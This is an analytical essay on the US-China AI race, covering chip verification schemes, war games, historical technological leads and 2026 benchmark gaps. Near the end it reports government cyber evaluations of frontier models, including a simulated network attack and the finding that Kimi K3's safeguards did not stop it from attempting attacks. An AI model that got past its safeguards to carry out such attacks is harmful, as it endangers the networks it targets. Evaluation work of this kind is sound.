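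Hardware could make some promises easier to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding to AI chips a secure processor that can prove how the chips have been used or block certain uses. Each bloc would suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in the processor. One remedy is to put two such processors in every device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ.

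Inspectors would also test finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000 at random, and someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If someone had tampered with only one device, the chance would be 0.1 per cent, and that one might be enough to extract a powerful model. The technology could take several years to develop, and countries would have to account for the many chips that lack it.

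Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more weight on the ability to withstand a rival's lead. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever path the technology takes. In the example, if such preparation raised the share a laggard could keep from 10 points to 30, the laggard would have nothing to gain from fighting. Resilience is the most practical of these remedies for a country that may fall behind, because it does not depend on trusting anyone.

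### What war games can show

Nobody can observe how leaders would behave just before superintelligence arrives, so researchers use role-playing games. The best-known, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams representing technology companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. The teams compete for researchers, data and compute, and decide what to build and how much to spend on safety.

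In 2024 the game's developers published lessons from 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a race usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it less priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Attacks on the chip supply chain slowed progress but did not stop it, and they made the situation less stable. The findings rest on the facilitators' impressions, so they do not give a probability that governments would use force.

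RAND has run exercises on the arrival of AGI in which participants play senior American officials facing a sudden crisis. Exercises like these are good for finding practical gaps, such as a decision that nobody has clear authority to make. They are less useful for predicting what Beijing would do, because Americans playing American officials do not have a Chinese government's information or fears.

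A written scenario works differently, because its writers choose every move. In *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Chinese spies steal the leading American model, and the United States responds with cyberattacks that do little damage. As the American lead grows, officials in Beijing consider action against Taiwan and officials in Washington plan for strikes on Chinese data centres. Each step gives the other side a reason for the next, which makes the commitment problem easy to follow. But each added step also makes the whole scenario less likely, however convincing it feels.

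Role-play has a more specific bias on this question. The designers of Intelligence Rising want to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and every player accepts that transformative AI is coming. Real leaders may not believe this, which Rendall and colleagues consider one of the main reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Players also risk nothing when they order an attack. The games are therefore better evidence of what governments might do if convinced that a rival was about to win than of how likely they are to become convinced.

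## What past technological leads did for leaders and laggards

Players in a war game accept that a rival is about to win, but real governments have had to judge for themselves whether that was true. The United States twice prepared for a gap that did not exist. Of the countries that did fall behind, some lost their independence and others lost very little.

### An industrial lag in the nineteenth century

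Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War (1839–42) is probably the best historical support for the fear of falling behind. European sailing ships had long commanded the open ocean, but they fought badly in shallow coastal waters and could rarely go far up a river. The historian Daniel Headrick, quoted in a review in the history journal Connections, judged that politics, technology and geography produced a three-century stalemate in Asian waters. Steam power ended that stalemate. Britain's iron steamer *Nemesis*, which The Victorian Web describes as flat-bottomed and not particularly seaworthy, could go up rivers against the wind and current and destroy forts and junks along the way.

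China did not launch a steam warship of its own until 1868, 27 years after the British steamship *Nemesis* first fought near Guangzhou. Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies* recounts how Britain made China trade at a low tariff and cede Hong Kong. In a second war (1856–60), British and French troops burned the emperor's summer palace and won further concessions. The Chinese state survived, but the harm lasted about a century. China regained control of its tariffs only around 1930, and British and American citizens kept special legal privileges there until 1943.

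Other peoples fared worse. *Imperialism and Technology* (Headrick, 2010) cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914. Steamboats took European soldiers inland, quinine protected them from malaria, and new rifles made conquest easier. Millions of people died under King Leopold's rule in the Congo, and German troops killed most of the Herero people in what is now Namibia.

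Headrick nevertheless calls technology a necessary but not sufficient explanation for these conquests. He thinks Britain conquered India more through better tactics and organisation than through better weapons. Some laggards also succeeded despite a large gap. The United States sent steamships to Japan in 1853 to demand trade. Japan responded by adopting Western industry and weapons, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia. Egypt had tried something similar earlier in the nineteenth century and failed. Since 1945, insurgents with much simpler weapons have beaten France, the Soviet Union and the United States, all of which controlled the air.

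Britain had been through most of an industrial revolution that China had not, and it led in ships, guns and military organisation at once. A lead of several months in AI would be comparable only if AI produced decades of progress in those months, as it might in an intelligence explosion.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In between, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The bombs it dropped on Japan helped end the war, although historians dispute how much, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week.

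Atomic bombs gave Washington much less control over Stalin. Poland's communists rigged an election in January 1947, and Czechoslovakia's seized power in February 1948. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. He supplied the city by air for 11 months, until Stalin reopened the routes.

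One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 an American military review, the Harmon report, concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe.

The American nuclear monopoly may still have restrained Stalin during the Berlin blockade. He did not shoot down the supply planes or march west, possibly because he feared the bomb, but he may never have intended to do either. The Soviet Union lost no territory, and its lag did harm mainly by diverting scarce money and labour to a crash nuclear programme while much of the country lay in ruins.

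Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that any AI lead would be decisive and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen agrees in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that coming second mattered less in the Cold War, but adds that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first. American restraint after 1945 depended partly on what American leaders wanted, so the American monopoly is weak evidence of how a more ruthless government would use one.

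The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. A month before the first Soviet test in 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date for one was mid-1953. Soviet spies had supplied the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and Soviet engineers copied it.

### Whether nuclear superiority wins disputes

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 for evidence that nuclear weapons gave states leverage. In each episode, at least one state threatened to use force unless another changed something. Political scientists call this compellence, while deterrence aims to prevent an action. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

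| Who made the threat | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A state with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| A state without them | 32% |
| A nuclear state threatening a non-nuclear one | 16% |
| All other combinations | 33% |

After adjusting for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann could not distinguish the nuclear states' success rate from that of other states, so these figures do not show that nuclear weapons make threats fail. But they also found no sign that the weapons helped. Britain had nuclear weapons when Argentina refused its demand to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the United States had thousands when Iran refused to free the American embassy hostages in 1979. Sechser and Fuhrmann reason that a nuclear weapon is a poor tool for taking an island or rescuing a hostage, and that states making threats rarely care enough about a dispute to use one.

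Kroenig, by contrast, studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises and found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. He attributes this to its greater willingness to run risks. The two findings are partly compatible, because Kroenig studied only crises between nuclear states. However, Sechser and Fuhrmann object to the crisis dataset he used, because about 85 per cent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo. The dataset counts this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union.

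Kroenig defended the data on the political science blog Duck of Minerva and said his result held up under many different checks. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed the data and found that having weapons able to survive an attack mattered more than having more weapons. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. If their result holds, it fits Fearon's argument that a country can be far behind and still safe.

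Success rates may also hide differences in leverage. In a hypothetical example from another post on Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. If each group gets its way half the time, their success rates are identical, but the strong states gain three times as much. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, nuclear states made demands about territory or leadership in 51 per cent of their threats, compared with 72 per cent for other states. Nuclear states therefore do not seem to have made more ambitious demands, though this is only a rough measure of how much they asked for.

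Most of the threats in these collections had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count only ten nuclear threats since 1945 that aimed to make the target change course. The three that plausibly worked were the American threat to Japan in 1945, threats in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They expect nuclear advantage to matter most when the threat surprises its target. A government that knows about a rival's weapons can avoid a dispute it would lose, but Japan did not know the Americans had the bomb.

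A country that revealed a powerful new AI capability without warning might get a concession that a well-known lead would not bring. But when the United States used the atomic bomb, Japan was already close to defeat and had no means of retaliating against American cities. China and the United States could both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### The German bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Fear that Hitler would get the bomb first helped start the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

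Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists never completed a working reactor. The United States was therefore years ahead when it thought it might be losing the race for a bomb, and it learned this only in November 1944, when investigators read captured papers in Strasbourg.

In 1939 it was reasonable to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. It had excellent physicists, access to uranium and a head start, and even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly justified a great effort to prevent it. Later decisions are harder to justify on those grounds. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test, and the United States used the bomb on Japan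 instead. The project gave the United States a monopoly on the bomb, which the Soviet Union then raced to end.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that a "missile gap" was opening.

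Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* (Arms Control Association) traces how forecasts of Soviet missiles changed. The table adds figures from a declassified Defense Department history, Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, and the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

| Source of the estimate | Date it refers to | Estimated Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Actual number |
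|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 2 at year's end |
| Air Force, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 | 2 at year's end |
| Joint estimate, 1959 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | No more than 4 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | Mid-1961 | About 50 | No more than 4 |
| Air Force, 1960 | Mid-1961 | About 200 | No more than 4 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | No more than 4 |

The figure of four comes from an October 1963 estimate in the State Department's published records, which puts all the deployed first-generation missiles at a single complex. That figure excludes launch pads at the test range, which the September 1961 estimate included. Even allowing for that, the Air Force's estimate for mid-1961 was off by a factor of about 50. The United States had been ahead all along. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one.

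Much of this uncertainty was unavoidable. Foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union, and Western agencies had no well-placed spies in its missile programme for most of the 1950s. President Eisenhower stopped flights by the U-2 spy plane for 16 months because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. Bird and Bird also point out that one photograph could confirm a missile base, but analysts needed pictures of every possible site to show that there were no others. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. A year later, American intelligence still had good coverage of only a little more than half the likely areas.

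The forecasters' biggest mistake was misjudging how many missiles Soviet leaders would choose to build. They mostly estimated how many the Soviet Union could build, and it could have built many more than it did. But its leaders decided the first model was too cumbersome to deploy widely and waited for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hid this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

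Self-interest made the errors worse. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, consistently gave the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy relied on its figures in the 1960 presidential campaign, although officials had given him lower ones. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but were more accurate about ICBMs. In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA accepted that the estimates contributed to the crisis but blamed the alarm mainly on the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights.

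Bird and Bird report that the events of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The country also spent more on science and student aid, which was probably a benefit, but the arms race that followed did greater harm. The United States deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviet Union then built up its ICBMs and had overtaken the United States by about 1970. The mistaken belief in a missile gap had helped to cause this arms race and, at one point, a serious risk of nuclear war.

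### Leading by use

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. Many scholars instead hold that it rises by dominating a new industry and taking the profits before others catch up. The advantage Ding describes builds slowly, because each industry must redesign its machines and retrain its workers before productivity grows. He concludes that it goes to the country with the most people who can adapt the technology, which may not be the country that invented it or has the best scientists.

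His account of the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, compares Germany and the United States. Germany led the most advanced science-based industry of the time. A British chemist made the first successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1913 German companies produced more than 80 per cent of the world's supply. If dominating new industries were enough, Germany should have become the leading economic power.

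The United States did so instead, and Ding attributes this mainly to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough for factories to make interchangeable parts. American gunmakers developed many of the techniques, and mechanics then took them to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Each new industry needed slightly different tools, and the toolmakers used what they learned from one customer to serve the next.

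Ding emphasises the training behind this process. American technical schools and land-grant colleges trained many practical mechanical engineers, and professional societies standardised screws and parts. Germany had excellent university scientists but was worse at spreading mechanical skills to ordinary factories. By 1913 the United States made about a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than Germany and Britain combined.

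The advantage took decades to build and lasted decades more. Britain, which had led the first industrial revolution, lost its rank but kept getting richer. Its case suggests that a country can be second in a general-purpose technology without catastrophe, at least if the leader is friendly.

The United States' huge population, cheap resources and single market offer an obvious alternative to Ding's explanation. Germany's lead in chemistry also mattered more in war than in manufacturing statistics. A process for making ammonia from air, in industrial use from 1913, let Germany keep producing explosives when a British blockade cut off imported nitrates. Leading this one industry helped Germany fight the First World War for four years, although it still lost.

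If AI spreads as machine tools did, having the best model will matter less than how many firms and armed forces can use a good one. Ding adds in ChinAI that the drawbacks of American chip controls look larger if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, because China would have that time to build its own chip industry.

### How hard it is to copy a leader

People who expect laggards to catch up cheaply have several good examples.

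| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship, entry into service | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| ICBM, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Advanced stealth fighter, entry into service | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 |

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the last row is the better guide to modern weapons. They contrast Germany's quick imitation of HMS *Dreadnought* with China's long effort to match the American F-22 fighter. Before the First World War, an industrial country could copy a rival's battleship with much the same factories and skills it used for civilian goods. A stealth fighter contains far more parts and software, and a small change in one component can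 cause problems in another. Engineers learn to solve these problems through years of testing, and much of what they know is not written down, so a spy cannot steal it. China obtained much American aircraft data by hacking, but its J-20 fighter entered service with engines based on an older Russian design.

The J-20 also shows the limits of this argument. China has since fitted its own engines and built the aircraft in large numbers, so complexity delayed the program but did not stop it. Still, twelve years would be a very long lead in AI, even if the follower eventually caught up.

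Only some parts of AI are easy to copy. Stolen model weights work as well as the originals, whereas stolen aircraft drawings don't give a country the skill to build the aircraft. But the factories that make advanced chips depend on the kind of accumulated skill that Gilli and Gilli describe, and a laggard could need many years to build its own.

### How far the cases reach

There has been only one nuclear monopoly, and very few nuclear threats. Historians also tend to study leads that had dramatic results. The *Nemesis* is famous because Britain won. Technological leads would look less decisive if historians also counted every military invention that helped its owner for a few years and then spread. Selection affects the nuclear data too. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* notes that ambitious states and those facing dangerous enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so it is hard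 to separate the effects of the weapons from those of the states' existing traits.

The most serious limit of these precedents is that no earlier technology did the research that improved it. People had to design better atomic bombs and find each new use for machine tools. A reader commenting on a post in Ding's newsletter objected that he hardly considers the possibility of massive improvement in a short time. The objection is fair, because anyone who argues from electricity or the atomic monopoly that an AI lead must fade is assuming that AI will develop at roughly the pace of those technologies, which is the point in dispute.

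But the same limit applies to those who expect catastrophe. If AI has no precedent, the Opium Wars are not evidence of what will happen to a country that falls a few months behind, and the case for a decisive lead has to rest on evidence about AI itself.

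## Who leads in AI in 2026, and whether China is racing

American companies had the most capable AI models throughout 2026, and by most measurements the best Chinese models were about half a year behind. It is harder to say whether the United States leads in AI as a whole, because test scores don't cover chips, factories or armies. They also can't show what either government wants.

### From test scores to months

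Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

To calculate such a gap, one counts the months from an American model's release until a Chinese model matches its score. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and it scored 144.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came out on 25 July and scored 145.3, so China was four months behind at that level. The gap varies with the American model chosen. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's May 2025 model narrowly failed to match o1, and the Qwen model passed it in July, which makes the gap seven months. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 146.8, and DeepSeek's newest model still fell short of that in December. Epoch's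 margins of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen model also overlap almost completely, so it isn't certain that the Chinese model had caught up in July.

Epoch AI publishes a separate figure for how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind on average. This figure compares open and closed models regardless of country, though people often quote it as the American lead because most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

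The same open models were about 8 index points behind. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress, not four. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps, and a large American release opens a wide gap in points at once, while the count of months starts from zero. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports both a range for the current gap and a figure from a fitted trend for Kimi K3, the Chinese model that caused the most alarm in 2026. The trend figure is steadier but would hide a sudden change.

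### What governments found when they tested Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together, and treats a model's chance of solving a question as depending only on the difference between the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

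CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's report, which used tests DeepSeek chose, implied a gap of about two months. Some of CAISI's results show how both organizations could have reported honestly.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
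| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

Both models score close to the maximum on the science and mathematics tests, so those tests can show little difference between them. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so no developer could have practised on it. A company can look good on public tests without cheating, because it naturally improves what it can measure.

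CAISI isn't neutral. NIST, which houses it, describes it as a key part of its efforts to secure American leadership in AI, and Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. Which result Washington would prefer is also unclear, because a wide gap would make American industry look good, while a narrow one would strengthen the case for tighter controls.

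A later evaluation by CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That result comes mainly from 70 tests of narrow skills. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, notes in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that the gap was somewhat longer on tests that require many steps in a row.

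### Percentages and rankings

Other widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026), in a machine-written digest, reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. By October the gap was about 3 per cent, "the lowest on record", according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

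None of these percentages can be converted into a lead in months. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6 per cent less than GPT-5.5 on the science questions and 44 per cent less on PortBench. Since both gaps are between the same two models, the size of a gap depends as much on the test as on the countries' AI capabilities.

Rankings also mislead, because a comparison favours whichever country has just launched a model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. It also finished ahead of Anthropic's more expensive Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index compiled by the testing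 company Artificial Analysis, and ninth by the middle of September. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models.

By late November the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. These scores aren't directly comparable with July's, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. Tom's Hardware suggests that China could now be up to nine months behind, because Washington has restricted the renting of chips abroad and American companies have made distillation harder. That figure is a forecast, and the latest measurement the article cites, also from Epoch, is six to seven months.

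| Who measured | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
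| Epoch, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These results are more consistent with each other than the headlines about them were. They are not evidence that China had caught up in July or, so far, that it has dropped out of the range it has kept to since 2023.

### What a gap in months leaves out

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and its Chinese rival releases its own immediately, a measured gap of six months is actually nine. The gap could also be smaller than measured. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary, which may make it harder to see how good they are.

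A secret state project would not appear in any ranking. A large one would need many thousands of advanced chips, which China is short of, so it would probably have to take them from companies whose progress is visible. That makes such a project less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A gap in months also shows who invented something first, not who can use it. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Being half a year behind did not put the Chinese models at a disadvantage on that task. OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35, so low prices aren't unique to China.

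### The lead Anthropic wants

Anthropic wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. With that lead, China would not match a major American advance made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks this would give democracies time to set rules for AI and more leverage in safety talks with Beijing.

Such a lead would be well above the average gap Epoch has recorded since 2023, which is about seven months, compared with Anthropic's minimum of 12. The widest gap was 14 months. Anthropic's case that the lead is within reach rests on chips and on the claim that Chinese companies have stayed close by copying American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States, just above that minimum. Anthropic does not explain why 12 months would be enough when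 seven is not, and the answer must depend on how quickly AI is improving at the time.

### Chips, electricity, people and data

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the contest has no single finish line. He divides it into frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology and standards the world uses, and the building of AI into machines such as robots, vehicles and weapons. A country can lead in one of these without leading in the others.

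The American advantage is largest in compute. Kahl estimates that American companies have roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and puts the Chinese share at about 10 per cent. The ratio is higher, at roughly 16 to one, according to 80,000 Hours, which also estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The production gap is wider because China obtains much of its computing power from abroad. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips that it has bought, smuggled or rented.

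China's own chips are weaker as well as fewer. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do about 25 times as many operations a second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at the low precision that suits running a finished model. Huawei is not expected to produce enough chips to make up the difference. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the total computing power of Huawei's output will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

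People who expect China to catch up anyway usually mention its electricity, its engineers and its data. Qian argued in December 2026 that none of the three matters much at the frontier in the near term.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Abundant electricity lets China run less efficient chips more cheaply, but the number of chips it has still limits how much computing it can do.

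Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, and a chip shortage makes it harder for their staff to try out ideas. These figures are good evidence that few established researchers have gone home. They are weaker evidence about new graduates who never leave China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of the country's best are staying. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Qian treats this as a weakness, but DeepSeek has also used its small staff well to stay within a year of the frontier.

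Data has become less of an advantage for China because companies have changed how they train models. In pre-training, a model learns from vast amounts of text, most of it from the internet, which other developers also use. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and Chinese platforms rarely share their data. In post-training, developers use specialised tasks and examples to teach the model particular skills. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. Surveillance camera records are of little use in post-training, and China's industry for producing the specialised material is young.

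Qian's argument is about the period, perhaps a few years, in which the United States might slow its AI development. Over 10 or 20 years, cheap power and a steady supply of engineers could matter a good deal by helping China build a chip industry.

### Companies, customers and armies

China has more companies near its own frontier than the United States has near its. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. CAISI rated a Moonshot model the best in China in November 2025, DeepSeek held that position in April 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ahead of Zhipu's best model on cyber tasks by July. One company's failure is therefore unlikely to set China back far, but none of these companies has taken the global lead.

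Chinese models have spread well beyond China. In the United States, Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run them on their own servers. El Financiero describes a San Francisco start-up, Polsia, that cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model for most of its work. Its founder said he would just use Anthropic if cost were not a problem. Chinese companies have earned little from this popularity. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together take in about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies use revenue to pay for the next generation of chips.

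Military use is the hardest to compare. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of a CNAS report that puts China's AI three to 12 months behind. CNAS thinks that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses have kept the Chinese military from deploying them widely. Anthropic says the Chinese military is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. Buying a system does not show that it works in battle, and neither account compares the two armed forces in practice.

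Kahl expects these differences to last. The United States would lead in advanced AI services, while China would spread cheaper technology around the world and build it into factories and machines. He calls this "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", meaning two unequal AI powers and no winner. He thinks Washington's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China made this outcome more likely.

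Kahl and Qian agree about most of the facts but draw different conclusions. Kahl sees strength in factories and foreign markets as a form of leadership, while Qian thinks Americans confuse these strengths with a lead at the frontier and so feel threatened even when their models are well ahead. Who is right depends on whether AI systems will soon do most AI research. If they do, the country with the best models and most chips could take the lead in robotics and manufacturing too, and the balance Kahl describes would not last. If they don't, factories and customers will matter more than a few months' lead in models.

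### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, gave the company a lead of some months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* confirms that the model was an unusual advance. In February the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview was well above that trend.

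The known benefits were defensive, such as bug fixes in Firefox that also protected its users in China. Chinese organisations couldn't use the model, and one Chinese security analyst compared it to an enemy's "fully automatic Gatling gun". But there is no public sign that the United States used its advantage to force a concession from anyone, though secret use against foreign networks might not have become public.

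Anthropic's lead over American competitors was brief. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available by the end of April, also far exceeded the earlier trend. China's Kimi K3 was still behind in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models the institutes had tested earlier completed it in six and seven.

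On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. So more than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, China's best model was still well behind in cyber capability, though it could occasionally complete a task that had recently been beyond nearly all models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies would be harder targets.

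Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and the testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview, but nobody can control who uses a model once its weights are public. The American lead therefore gave defenders a few months to repair their software before weaker but uncontrolled tools arrived.

This lead also belonged to a company rather than a state. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release the model's successor, Mythos 5. A lead of a few months is worth less to a government that spends part of that time deciding what to do with it.

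### What China says it wants

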